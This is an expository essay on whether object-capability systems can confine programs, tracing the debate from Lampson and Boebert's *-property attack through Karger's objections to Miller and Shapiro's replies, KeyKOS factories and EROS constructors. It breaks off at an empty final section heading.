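# Whether object-capability security can restrict how information and authority spread in software

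## Capabilities, authority and the problem of confining a program

Object-capability security lets a program use a resource, such as a file, a network connection or another program, only if the program holds an unforgeable reference to that resource. This reference, called a capability, both identifies the resource and permits its use. The idea dates from 1966. Henry Levy's survey *Capability-Based Computer Systems* lists machines that used it, including Plessey's System 250 of 1969 and IBM's System/38 of 1978. Since 1984 computer scientists have disputed whether capabilities alone can keep access and data from spreading to programs that should not have them.

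A tax program makes a good test case. It has to read its user's income records to fill in the return, so the user cannot protect the records by withholding them. The user needs to stop the program from sending them anywhere else, especially to the company that wrote it.

Both access and data can spread between programs. Access spreads if, for example, the tax program starts without a network connection and another program gives it one. Data spreads if the tax program copies the records into a file and another program reads that file and sends it on. Preventing the spread of access does not by itself prevent the spread of data. Even if an operator permanently froze every access right on the machine, a salary figure could still move from file to file through programs that each did only what their rights allowed.

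*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Lampson described a customer who wants to run a service, a program written by someone else, on private data. Wrong answers give the customer evidence that the service has done its job badly, but there is usually no sign when it leaks the data.

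Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program. This requires only that no program, however it is written, can leak information while confined. A program may stop working under confinement, as when a tax program that has to contact its maker crashes.

Lampson listed several ways the service could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data into a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could also use covert channels, which are paths not intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine. Requiring a confined program to keep no memory between calls and call no other program would stop all these leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another program if the customer trusts the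 called program or confines it too. If the tax program uses a currency converter that the customer doesn't trust, the converter must also be confined.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro, who defend capability systems, compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from the days before wireless. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer can still type in her finances, because she can see that no wires come out of the box. The comparison works because she has the calculator itself. If the manufacturer offered the same calculations on his web site, she could not tell what lay behind it, and Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine such a service. A tax program that the user runs on her own machine is therefore a candidate for confinement, but a tax web site is not.

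### The access matrix

Lampson had already supplied the standard way to draw who may do what. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, proposed a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource. A subject is the smallest unit of running software that can have access rights of its own (Lampson's word was "domain"). Each cell lists what that subject may do with that resource. For the tax program and two neighbours on the same machine, the matrix might look like this:

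| | Income records | Tax return | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax program | read | write | |
| Mail program | | read | send |
| Backup program | read | read | |

On a real machine most of the cells are empty, so nobody stores the whole table. A designer can store the filled cells by column, giving each resource an access control list of the subjects that may use it and how. The list for the income records would contain "tax program: read" and "backup program: read". The designer can instead store the cells by row, giving each subject a capability list, or C-list. The tax program's C-list would contain "income records: read" and "tax return: write".

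*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two designs are not equivalent, although many people had concluded that they were because both kinds of list hold the same facts. The paper's main reason is sound. Security depends on how the cells of the matrix may change, and the matrix is a snapshot that contains no rules about that.

Lampson's original paper on the access matrix included rules for how rights spread, though most people who teach the matrix leave them out. The owner of a resource could add rights to any cell in its column, and each right had a "copy flag" that determined whether a holder could pass it on. Without this mechanism, Lampson wrote, nothing could prevent an undebugged subordinate program from "wantonly giving away access". He also noted that under his rules a program could not stop its subordinate from cooperating with an independent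 third program, such as to cheat on a test.

Whether the table is stored by rows or by columns also affects how programs refer to resources. Under access control lists, a program needs a separate way to name a file, such as a path, and it can try any name; the system then checks that file's list. A program with a C-list can name only what is on its list.

Access control lists also need names, in their case for subjects. Running programs start and stop so often that lists of them are hard to keep up to date, so designers mostly list user accounts instead. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects. On the desktop computers of their day, the three rows of the matrix above would have been a single row for the user, so the tax program would have had the network connection after all.

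### Capabilities in the 1966 design

The C-list goes back to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who designed it for a computer that many people would use at once. In their design, every computation runs inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities. Each entry points to a resource, such as a segment of memory, and specifies the permitted actions, such as read, read and write, or execute. The program never handles the pointer. It gives the entry's position in the list to the supervisor (the trusted core of the operating system), which follows the pointer. The program therefore cannot refer to any resource that is not on its list.

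*Capability-Based Computer Systems* gives the example of a program writing a record to a file. The program calls the file system and passes it the record and a capability for the file. The capability identifies the file and determines whether the program may write to it.

Capability security depends on programs being unable to edit their own capabilities. If a program could change the identifier in its capability for a scratch file, it could reach any file on the machine. So only the hardware or the operating system writes to a program's capability list. The program can ask to move an entry, delete it, make a weaker version of it, or send it to another subject.

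Dennis and Van Horn allowed for that kind of transfer from the beginning. *Early Capability Architectures* describes their GRANT operation, which lets a computation copy one of its capabilities into a subordinate's list and specify the access rights that go with it. A matching operation, UNGRANT, deletes a capability from the subordinate's list. Passing a capability to another subject is called delegation, and passing a weaker version, such as read-only access to a file that the giver can also write, is called attenuation.

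### Four ways to get a reference

Miller and Shapiro restate the 1966 design in terms of object-oriented programming. An object is a piece of running code together with its private state, which consists of references to other objects. Files, programs and printers are all objects, so the design no longer separates subjects that act from resources that are acted on. One object uses another by sending it a message, and it can send messages only to objects it already holds references to. A capability in such a system is called an object capability.

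Writers on security like to give programs human names, so let Alice, Bob and Carol be three running programs. A program can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- Initial conditions: Alice already holds a reference to Bob when the system starts.
- Parenthood: Alice creates Carol, and at that moment Alice gets the only reference to Carol in existence.
- Endowment: as Alice creates Carol, Alice chooses which of her own references Carol starts life with. If Alice includes the one to Bob, Carol can send messages to Bob.
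- Introduction: Alice sends Bob a message that contains a reference to Carol. Bob can keep the reference and use it later.

Access spreads among existing programs through introduction. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must hold a reference to Carol, which she passes on, and a reference to Bob, which she uses to send him the message. Without a reference to Bob, her code cannot give him anything.

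Miller and colleagues contrast this with the popular comparison of capabilities to door keys. People can copy a key and give it to anyone they meet, but an object capability can travel only along existing paths of references. Miller and Shapiro summarize the consequence as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no path between them, no sequence of messages can create one.

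The tax program can now start with two references, one for reading the income records and one for writing the return. The part of the system that launched it holds the only reference to it. The tax program can get a network connection only from an object that can reach both the program and the connection, so the user has to worry only about the launcher and anything the launcher introduces to the program, not every program on the machine.

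This assumes that the return file stores text and cannot store references. If it could store references, the tax program could write its capability for the income records to the file, and the mail program could get that capability by reading the file.

### Permission and authority

Suppose Alice may read `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts, and Bob may not. Alice can also send messages to Bob. If Alice's code reads the file and sends Bob the text, he learns everything in the file even though he still has no permission to open it.

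Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission is the right to use a resource directly, and Bob has no permission to read the file. Authority covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it, so Bob does have authority to read the file. The access matrix shows permissions, but authority also depends on what the programs do. If Alice's code had ignored Bob, he could not have read the file, even with the same permissions.

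The tax program's row in the matrix has an empty cell under "network connection". But if the mail program sends each finished return to the user's accountant, the tax program has the authority to send the accountant anything it can write into the return, such as a full copy of the income records in a comment field. A check of permissions alone would find nothing wrong, because no access right has been transferred and the tax program holds only the rights it needs to work.

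The literature does not use these words consistently. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, shares two authors with *Paradigm Regained* but defines authority simply as a subject's ability to access a resource. This matters when comparing claims across papers. "This system limits the spread of authority" may mean only that Bob cannot obtain a reference to the file. It may also mean that Bob cannot learn or change the file's contents by any route, which is a much stronger claim and needs a different proof.

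### Ambient authority and least authority

Most everyday software relies on what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. When a Unix program asks to open a file, for example, it supplies the file's name but no credentials, and the system accepts or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through.

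Two Unix commands show the difference. Both copy the contents of one file into another, and Miller and Shapiro set them side by side:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes `cp` only the two names, and `cp` opens the files itself. It must therefore be able to read and write every file the user might name, so a bug in `cp`, or a malicious replacement for it, puts all of those files at risk.

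With `cat`, the shell first opens both files and passes the program two file descriptors, which are numbers that refer to open files, much like positions in a C-list. The program reads from one and writes to the other. It doesn't receive the files' names, and the two descriptors are all the access this job requires.

In practice, Unix runs `cat` with all of the user's authority, just as it does `cp`. The example shows how little access `cat` needs, but Unix does not enforce that limit. Unix does, however, already have the machinery for the second style. Miller and Shapiro say that object-capability systems differ from ordinary ones mostly by removing the first style, and much less by elaborating the second.

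Such a removal aims for least authority, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. An older formulation, from Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, uses the term "least privilege". Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "privilege" means permission or authority, and they think the difference is enormous. The tax program supports their view, since it had the least permission possible and could still get the records off the machine.

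Their everyday example of excess authority is a game of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for a saved game. On the operating systems they considered, the game could also search the player's email and sell what it found, without any part of the system malfunctioning. Ambient authority also makes possible the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

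Least authority requires dividing software into small subjects as well as limiting the rights of each one. If all of a user's programs share one set of rights, nobody can give a game fewer rights than a mail program. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that each running instance must be a separate subject with its own rights, though they add that this is not sufficient.

### Two rules for classified information

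The historical dispute over capabilities centers on two rules for systems that hold secrets at several levels. Each subject has a clearance, and each resource has a classification. The Simple Security Property allows a subject to read only resources classified at or below its clearance. The \*-property (pronounced "star property") allows a subject to write only to resources classified at or above its clearance.

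Take two levels, with one program and one file at each. Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. The rules permit the following and nothing more:

| | Low file | High file |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (low clearance) | read, write | write |
| Bob (high clearance) | read | read, write |

The rule about reading keeps Alice out of the High file, but it isn't enough on its own. Bob could read the High file and copy its contents into the Low file, where Alice could read them without breaking any rule. The \*-property prevents this by denying Bob the right to write to the Low file. Bob is in the same position as the tax program, which the user has to let read the secret but has no reason to trust afterwards.

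The \*-property stops Bob from sending Alice anything, even a harmless note. The two rules protect only secrecy, so Alice may fill the High file with rubbish, though she cannot read it back. If the rules were applied to the tax program, the income records would be high and the network low. The return would also have to be high, because a program with high clearance wrote it, so a mail program with low clearance could not read it. To mail the return, a user would need a trusted person or program to lower its classification first.

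In a capability system, each right in the table is a capability that the program holds. Enforcing the \*-property then means ensuring that Bob never obtains a capability to write to the Low file. This is easy to arrange at the start, but Alice legitimately holds that capability, and she can write to a file that Bob can read.

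## The case that capability systems cannot contain authority

Earl Boebert's *On the Inability of an Unmodified Capability Machine to Enforce the \*-Property* (7th DoD/NBS Computer Security Conference, 1984) describes an attack in which Alice leaves her capability in the Low file for Bob to find. Miller and colleagues dispute the paper's general claim but credit it with "tremendous influence on later research".

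Boebert used "unmodified capability machine" to mean a machine in which only capabilities control a program's access to storage. Boebert's claim is about what capabilities can do alone. A designer could always add a second check, but then something other than capabilities would be enforcing the rule.

### Boebert's construction

The construction keeps Alice, Bob and their two levels but replaces the Low and High files with memory segments. An oracle with access to every clearance and classification hands out the capabilities. It applies the Simple Security Property and the \*-property without error, so an administrator's mistake cannot explain the result.

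Alice and Bob therefore start with exactly the rights that the two rules permit. The attack then goes as follows:

| Step | Action | What the two rules say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice writes her write-Low capability into the Low segment | Alice may write to Low |
| 2 | Bob reads the Low segment and takes the capability | Bob may read Low, but he now has write access to it, which breaks the \*-property |
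| 3 | Bob reads a secret from the High segment | Bob may read High |
| 4 | Bob writes the secret into the Low segment | The \*-property forbids this, but the machine accepts Bob's capability |
| 5 | Alice reads the secret from the Low segment | Alice may read Low |

No step violates the Simple Security Property, and nobody forges a capability. Alice reads only from Low, and the secret is already there when she reads it. The oracle would have denied Bob the right to write to Low, but Bob never requests it.

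A stricter oracle would not help much. If it denied Alice the right to write to Low, she could not save her own work. If it denied Bob the right to read Low, he would lose all the unclassified material he needs, and the attack would still succeed because the rules let Alice write to High. She could leave the capability there, and Bob could collect it from his own segment.

Alice and Bob do have to cooperate, but Bob is a program. The officer who runs it may have a high clearance and be loyal, yet not know that it contains a Trojan horse, which is hidden code that acts on someone else's behalf. The \*-property is meant for this case.

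### The general argument

Boebert's attack is one instance of an argument that several authors made between 1984 and 2001. It has three premises:

1. Holding a capability is enough to use it.
2. Whoever can use a capability can copy it to another program.
3. The system does not see the copy.

If all of these are true, whoever hands out the capabilities at the start cannot know who will hold them later.

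In Boebert's machine, holding a capability is enough to use it by definition, since the machine checks nothing else. Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, likewise treats this as part of what "capability" means, with possession "both necessary and sufficient" for access. He cites a taxonomy by Kain and Landwehr that shows how this works in practice. In a conventional machine such as Plessey's System 250, a capability receives its access rights when the system creates it, and copying it leaves those rights unchanged. When a program uses the capability, the processor compares the request with those rights without checking which program made it.

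Li Gong's *A Secure Identity-Based Capability System* (1989), which Miller and colleagues quote, is the clearest source for the claim that users can also copy capabilities. Gong cites Boebert for the view that a classic capability system can neither enforce the \*-property nor solve the confinement problem. The main pitfall, in words Gong quotes, is that "the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access".

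Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001) made a similar claim in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control*, after comparing formal models of several kinds of access control. One was trust management, in which statements about who trusts whom determine who may do what. They wrote that delegation under trust management can limit how far access rights spread, and that capabilities offer no such limit. Their model of capabilities as references includes a Pass operation that lets any holder give a capability to any other subject. They therefore assumed the lack of a limit rather than finding it in a working system.

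Gong also says most directly that the system does not detect the copy. He wrote that a capability is "just a bit string", so it can spread in many ways without the kernel or the server that provides the resource detecting it. Karger makes the weaker claim that capability systems normally let access rights flow freely from one subject to another as part of procedure calls. He contrasts this with Multics, an operating system that used access control lists. On Multics, rights could pass between subjects only when the operating system intervened, and it could then also compare clearances.

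This contrast explains why the objectors thought access control lists were safer on this point. Suppose a system uses access control lists, and Alice tells Bob the name of the Low file. When Bob tries to write to the file, the system looks up Bob and can refuse him because his clearance is too high. Boebert's machine checks only the capability, which is the same whether Alice or Bob presents it.

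### Karger's objection

Paul Karger raised the problem slightly before Boebert did. Karger and Herbert (1984) proposed a modified capability machine in *An Augmented Capability Architecture to Support Lattice Security and Traceability of Access*, at a symposium that opened in April of that year.

According to the dissertation, capability systems have "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Karger tests this claim by asking whether a system can support the lattice model, which extends the two rules for classified information to many levels and separate categories of secret.

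In his example, a user with a high clearance runs a program that analyses missile trajectories and passes it a capability for a secret data file. The program already has a capability to write to a Low file. A Trojan horse in the program copies the secret data into the Low file. Someone without clearance collects the data later, so Alice does not need to be active during the attack.

The write capability need not come with the program, because the Trojan horse could pick it up from any object that everyone may read. Karger points out that storing it there does not violate security, since the capability gives access only to a Low file. A guard that checks for improper transfers would therefore allow somebody to put it there, perhaps months before the attack.

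The maker of the tax program could use the same trick by building in a capability to write to one of his own files. The program could then copy the user's income records to that file even if she refused it a network connection.

Karger also describes a theft that the two rules would not catch, because the thief and the victim have the same clearance. The thief writes the trajectory program. When the victim runs it and passes it a capability for her data, the program saves a copy of that capability in a file. Later the thief runs the program himself, and it gives him the copy.

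Disabling the victim's capability as soon as her run ends would not prevent this, because the thief could run a second instance of the program at the same time and receive the capability through a list that both instances share. Forbidding programs to write to shared capability lists would stop him, though Karger thought this would make such programs much less useful.

The victim would also have trouble finding out who had access to her data. With access control lists, a security officer can learn this by reading the file's list. In a capability system, the officer has to search every capability list on the machine. Karger gives this as one reason most commercial systems used access control lists.

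IBM recognized this danger in its System/38, which had two kinds of pointer. An unauthorized pointer worked only after the system had separately checked the user's rights, while an authorized pointer carried its rights with it, as a capability does. According to Karger, IBM advised users in its manuals to avoid authorized pointers, because a user could pass one to someone who was not authorized to use the object. An object's owner could still create authorized pointers to it, so a program could get around the lattice model.

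### Hydra, PSOS and KeyKOS

Karger reviews several earlier attempts by designers of capability systems to solve the problem. Hydra, a system from Carnegie-Mellon University, let a caller withhold a special right called "unconfined rights" from a program it ran. The program then could not store data or capabilities in any object it had inherited. It could create new objects but not share them, and otherwise it could modify only the arguments its caller had passed.

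Karger found Hydra's confinement too strict. Hydra blocked writes that the lattice model would have allowed, so ordinary software would probably fail under confinement even when all its work was at a single security level. For example, a text editor that kept its recovery file in an inherited object could no longer save to it. He also thought formally verifying software was so difficult that users would have to treat most of their software as untrusted. Nearly everything, including compilers and the filing system, would therefore have to run under Hydra's restrictions.

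The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which had been designed but not built when Karger wrote, included an optional layer that prevented programs from storing write capabilities in protected documents. If the Low segment were such a document, this layer would stop Boebert's attack at the first step. Karger again objected that harmless programs that stored write capabilities would malfunction when moved to a PSOS machine that used the layer.

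These are complaints about usability. Karger does not show that a confined program in Hydra or PSOS could leak a secret, and Lampson's statement of the confinement problem allows a program to stop working when confined. But Karger's standard is reasonable for someone who has to run an office on the machine, because people will turn confinement off if it breaks the editor.

KeyKOS, a commercial capability system for IBM mainframes, fits Karger's general claim even less well. He accepts that it achieved confinement by checking which capabilities a new program held before the program started work. He objects mainly that this was slow. KeyKOS also prevented confined programs from reading Low data directly, so each read had to go through a trusted program, which took two calls and two returns. Karger compares the performance of calls in KeyKOS and another capability machine, but warns that the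 comparison is "highly suspect" because the benchmarks were so different.

Karger's evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the capability systems he knew either left the leak open or closed it by sacrificing compatibility or speed, not that capability systems are fundamentally unable to close it. His remedy was to have the system check clearances whenever a program uses a capability, so that holding the capability is no longer enough to gain access.

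### Programs that arrive over a network

*Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten, 1997) applied the objection to ordinary computers. It dealt with mobile code, meaning programs that a computer fetches over a network and runs, such as the small Java programs called applets that web browsers ran at the time.

In the passage that Miller et al. reproduce, Wallach et al. say that one program should not generally be able to delegate a privilege to another unless the system mediates the transfer. In an unmodified capability system, two programs that can exchange object references can share their capabilities without this mediation. Anyone who grants a capability must therefore trust the receiving program to look after it.

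This argument requires only a careless program, not classified levels or a conspiracy. Suppose a user gives a photo editor a capability for her picture folder, and the editor passes it to a plug-in she has never heard of. Although she approved only the editor, she now also depends on the plug-in and on every program the plug-in passes the capability to.

An administrator could perhaps inspect every program on a machine that runs only a few, but a browser can fetch new ones indefinitely. Wallach and his co-authors therefore say that the number of programs somebody must trust is unbounded, and they conclude that "it may be impossible to ever trust a simple capability system". The "may" is appropriate because the argument applies only to programs that can exchange references, and it does not show that every pair of programs must be able to exchange them.

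### Whether capabilities can go wherever data can

Even if holders can use and copy their capabilities, as all these papers argue, confinement might still be possible. A program that holds a capability but has nowhere to send it cannot spread access. To show that capability systems fail in general, an objector also needs to show that a useful program will always have somewhere to send a capability.

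Useful programs nearly always have somewhere to send data. The tax program has to write a return that other programs will read, and Alice has to write to Low, which Bob may read. The case against capabilities depends mostly on the premise that capabilities can travel wherever data can. If they can, each of these paths is also a path for access, and an operator can close it only by stopping the work.

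Boebert assumes that a right to write data is also a right to write capabilities. In the first step of his attack, Alice uses her right to write data to put a capability in the Low segment. Karger relies on the same assumption when he says that capabilities can be stored anywhere in the system. Others accepted it outside this dispute. Bishop's mathematical study of how rights and information spread described transferring the two as "fundamentally the same, as one would expect in a capability-based system".

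The premise is true of password capabilities, which are secret strings. Karger gives the example of a Monash University system in which each capability consisted of two 64-bit numbers, one naming the object and the other serving as its password. Programs kept these numbers in ordinary memory. A Trojan horse could give away access by revealing the password in a file, in a message or, given time, through a covert channel. The Monash designers knew this and added a mechanism to make stolen write passwords useless.

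Gong's remark about bit strings is accurate for systems that store capabilities as ordinary data, but it is much less clear whether it applies to machines that keep the two apart. The argument of Wallach and his co-authors depends least on this question, because programs that are allowed to exchange references can share capabilities even if the system separates references from data. Boebert's attack depends on it completely, because his oracle issued only read and write capabilities and so could not let Alice write data to Low without also letting her write capabilities there.

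## The case that object-capability systems can contain it

Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's attack works on the machine he described. They reply that nearly all real capability systems differ from it, because their connections can carry data without carrying capabilities. They also argue that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach, a constraint that critics such as Chander, Mitchell and Dean had left out of their models.

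### Four models of a capability

Miller and colleagues blame much of the dispute on the word "capability", which writers had used for several different designs. They compare four models. Access control lists store the access matrix by column. "Capabilities as rows" stores it by row and leaves open how the rows may change. Under "capabilities as keys", a holder can copy a capability and give it to anyone, as people do with door keys. In the object-capability model, a capability is an object reference, and objects pass it to one another only in messages.

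Six properties separate the models:

| | Access control lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always convey the right to use it? | no | unspecified | no | yes |
| Can subjects create new subjects? | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
| Does the power to edit access rights go by subject? | no, in practice | yes, in practice | yes | yes |
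| Must a subject select the authority it uses? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Are resources also subjects? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |
| Must Alice have access to Bob before she can pass him a right? | unspecified | unspecified | no | yes |

All four models share a seventh property, the ability to create new resources while the system runs. Miller and colleagues include it to distinguish these models from "POSIX capabilities", a fixed list of administrative powers in Unix, such as the power to change the owner of any file.

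Confinement depends on the property in the last row of the table. Under the keys model, Alice can give anyone a copy of her key to Carol. Under the object-capability model, she needs a reference to Bob before she can pass him a reference to Carol. Whoever sets up the system can therefore prevent the transfer by never giving Alice a reference to Bob, without restricting her own use of Carol.

Alice can grant access only to programs within her reach, which qualifies the remark Gong quoted that the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access. Miller and Shapiro make the same point about "discretionary" access control, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as a pattern in which whoever creates a resource has unquestioned authority to let others use it. Object capabilities do not fit that definition, because even if Alice created Carol, she cannot authorize Bob to use Carol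 unless she can reach Bob.

Miller and colleagues concede that the objection is true of capabilities as keys. Their real-world example is SPKI, which represents access rights as signed certificates that any holder can copy and give to anyone else. They also place the model of Chander and colleagues, with its unrestricted Pass operation, in this group.

### Why separate groups stay separate

The principle that "only connectivity begets connectivity" follows from the four ways of getting a reference. Suppose the objects on a machine fall into two groups, Left and Right, and no object in either group holds a reference to an object in the other. To connect the groups, some object would have to acquire the first reference that crosses between them. None of the four ways can supply it:

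- Initial conditions: by assumption, no reference crosses at the start.
- Parenthood: when an object in Left creates another, only the creator holds a reference to the new object. The new object therefore belongs to Left.
- Endowment: the new object starts with references that its creator already held, and all of those lead to objects in Left.
- Introduction: the sender must hold references to both the recipient and the object it introduces. If the sender is in Left, so are the other two, and the recipient gains only a reference within its own group.

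The same reasoning applies to Right. Since no single step can produce the first crossing reference, no sequence of steps can either. The argument doesn't depend on the objects' code, so it covers Trojan horses as well as honest programs.

A single reference in either direction would undo the separation. If Alice in Left holds a reference to Bob in Right, she can send him every reference she has, including one to herself, and he can then send her his. A third program that can reach both of them could also give one a reference to the other.

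KeyKOS, the commercial system that Karger had examined, could keep groups apart in this way. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) describes dividing the system's capabilities into separate groups when an operator first generates it. No capability will then point from one group into another, however many objects the programs create. (KeyKOS calls its capabilities "keys", but they are object capabilities and don't fit the keys model.) The paper adds that users want controlled sharing rather than complete isolation, as with a tax program whose return other programs have to read.

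Miller and colleagues also use connectivity to answer Wallach and his co-authors, who had feared that the number of programs somebody must trust was unbounded. They say Wallach's paper overlooked that a system might restrict which programs can exchange references. For example, a photo editor can pass on the picture folder only to plug-ins it can reach. This limits the programs the user depends on, but if she lets the editor use plug-ins, she still has to trust the editor with the folder or trust every plug-in it can reach.

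### Carrying data without carrying capabilities

Alice and Bob are not separate in Boebert's example, because both of them can use the Low segment. Miller and colleagues repair the example by distinguishing the right to read or write data from the right to read or write capabilities. The oracle applies the two rules for classified information as before, but never lets a program read or write capabilities across levels. Alice and Bob can then obtain at most these rights:

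| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (low clearance) | read and write data; read and write capabilities | write data |
| Bob (high clearance) | read data | read and write data; read and write capabilities |

Alice can still put her write-Low capability into the Low segment, since she and the segment are at the same level. The attack fails at the next step because Bob's right to read Low covers only data, so he cannot take the capability out. Alice cannot leave it in the High segment for him either, because she may write only data there. Bob can therefore read the secret but cannot write it to Low.

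Bob also cannot help Alice read the High segment directly, because he would have to give her a capability for reading it and he has no right to write anything at her level. Both rules therefore hold, and the machine still checks only capabilities, which was Boebert's test for an unmodified capability machine.

The repair works only if the system can tell a capability from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues call such systems partitioned or type-enforced. KeyKOS stores the two separately, with data in pages of 4,096 bytes and capabilities in nodes of sixteen slots. A message between programs also carries data and up to four capabilities as separate items. The kernel therefore handles every capability that passes from one program to another, contrary to Gong's claim that capabilities spread without the kernel detecting it.

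*KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) mentions a tool called Keybits that gives a program the bits characteristic of a capability, so it can sort a list of capabilities. Alice could write those bits into the Low segment, and Bob could read them. The bits would not give him access, because only the kernel can create a capability.

A programming language can keep data separate from references. In E, a language designed for object capabilities, no program can turn an integer into a reference. C++ allows this conversion, so Miller and Shapiro exclude C++ from the object-capability model.

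Password capabilities offer no such protection. Miller and Shapiro describe data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited", meaning that a program can have any number it can work out. A password capability is a number, so any program that works it out gains the access it grants.

Miller and colleagues accept Boebert's result for every system that cannot distinguish a transfer of data from a transfer of capabilities. They name Amoeba, a distributed operating system, as an example of a password capability system, but add that some password capability systems avoid the problem by design. They also cite a formal proof for EROS that controlling the two kinds of transfer independently is enough to enforce confinement and the \*-property.

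### How a factory confines the tax program

In the repaired example, an oracle chooses every capability that Alice and Bob start with. A user who buys a tax program has no such oracle, and the maker may have built in a capability to write to his own file. The user needs to know which capabilities the program will start with, but the maker may not want her to see his code.

Norman Hardy, who designed the KeyKOS solution, admitted that capabilities alone did not solve this problem. In his patent *Computer security system* (1986, filed in December 1983), Hardy wrote that in earlier systems either the user gave the program's author a key to her data or the author gave her a key to his program. Neither arrangement was acceptable if they didn't trust each other, because whoever received the key could steal from the other.

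Hardy's solution was the factory, a trusted object that creates running copies of a program and can report whether they will have a way to send data out. For the tax program it works as follows:

1. The maker asks the system for an empty factory and receives a builder's key to it.
2. He uses the builder's key to install the tax program, along with any capabilities that each copy should start with. The factory keeps a list of the installed capabilities that could change or send data outside a copy.
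3. He seals the factory, after which he cannot add any more capabilities of that kind. In return he receives a requestor's key, which he can give to customers.
4. The user passes the requestor's key to a factory of her own, which checks the maker's factory against the capabilities she is willing to allow. She learns whether it holds any others, but she doesn't see the program.
5. If the factory passes, she uses the requestor's key to order a copy. The factory creates it in storage that she supplies and gives her a key to it.
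6. She gives the copy a capability to read her income records and another to write the return.

Rajunas and colleagues give the example of a maker who installs a capability for his own supply of storage, so that each copy could save a customer's records there. The factory would fail the check because it contains a capability that the user did not approve.

The check allows some capabilities that lead outside. The tax program may need a table of tax rates, for example, and reading the table sends nothing to the maker. But an ordinary read-only capability would not be safe, because the maker could store the table together with a capability to write to his mailbox, which the tax program could then fetch and use.

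KeyKOS therefore has "sensory" keys. Any key a program fetches through a sensory key becomes either another sensory key or a null key, which does nothing. The tax program can read everything in the maker's structure but cannot change any of it, and the capability it gets for the mailbox is useless.

Rajunas and colleagues use the term "hole" for any other capability that leads outside. A user may accept a hole, such as one to a printing service she trusts, but she then depends on the code at the other end.

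The maker may also want to use someone else's currency converter. He can install a requestor's key for the converter's factory, and the check then counts the converter's holes as well as the tax program's. This implements Lampson's rule for programs that a confined program calls.

EROS, a later capability operating system by Shapiro and colleagues, uses a similar object called a constructor. Shapiro (2005) explained its tests in a mailing-list post. A constructor treats a capability as safe in three cases:

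- The kernel itself implements it, and it is on a short list of capabilities that are safe by definition.
- It is read-only and "weak", which has much the same effect as a sensory key.
- It leads to another sealed constructor that certifies its own products as safe by these tests.

Any other capability makes the product unconfined. The constructor applies the tests when the builder installs each capability and stores the result. When a user later asks whether the program will be confined, the constructor only has to look up that result, so the check takes almost no work when the program starts. This doesn't address Karger's complaint about the extra calls a confined program had to make.

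Miller and Shapiro describe a running program as getting its code and its initial references from parents. Normally one parent supplies both. With a factory, the maker supplies the code, and the user supplies the references and can verify that nobody else supplied any. In their simplified version, written in E, the factory stores only the program's text, so it has no capabilities to check. An unforgeable mark lets the user distinguish a genuine factory from an imitation.

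The user does not have to trust the tax program, however large it is, but she still has to trust the system that does the checking. Rajunas and colleagues put that system at 25,000 lines of kernel code and another 25,000 outside the kernel, including the code that creates factories.

The user can also undo the confinement. In an exchange with Shapiro about EROS, Brunswick (2005) asked whether a program could give a confined subsystem more capabilities later and so change its status. The model's rules allow this. If the user gives the tax program a network connection after the check, the program can send her records to its maker. Even without the connection, a copy of the records could leave hidden in the mailed return.

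### A channel that works in one direction

Miller and Shapiro use a factory to solve Boebert's problem without giving the kernel separate rights for data and capabilities. A user wants Alice, who has low clearance, to be able to send data to Bob, who has high clearance, and wants nothing to pass the other way. She creates both programs from factories, so she knows that neither has a connection she didn't supply. She then creates three things:

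- a variable that holds one integer;
- a writer, an object whose only operation stores an integer in the variable;
- a reader, an object whose only operation returns the integer in the variable.

Alice receives a reference to the writer, and Bob receives a reference to the reader. Alice can send Bob any data, one number at a time, though she cannot read any of the numbers back. Bob cannot send her anything, because the reader accepts no input from him.

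To repeat Boebert's attack, Alice would have to send a capability to the writer and Bob would have to get it from the reader. The writer accepts only integers, so the attempt fails immediately.

The channel is safe because of what its code does. Alice and Bob are still connected through the writer, the variable and the reader, and a writer with different code might pass on whatever Alice gave it. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that an analysis based only on who holds which references would support Boebert. The user can therefore restrict two programs she has never inspected, but she has to understand the few lines of code she wrote herself.

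The factory is essential because if Alice and Bob had already been running when the user met them, they might have had another connection that bypassed the one-way channel. Miller and Shapiro do not propose to take away rights that a program already has. The owner of a machine can impose the \*-property on everything only by setting it up at the start. Someone who arrives later can create an enclosed environment and admit only programs from factories. Even there, Miller and Shapiro claim to control only overt channels.

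### How well the reply holds up

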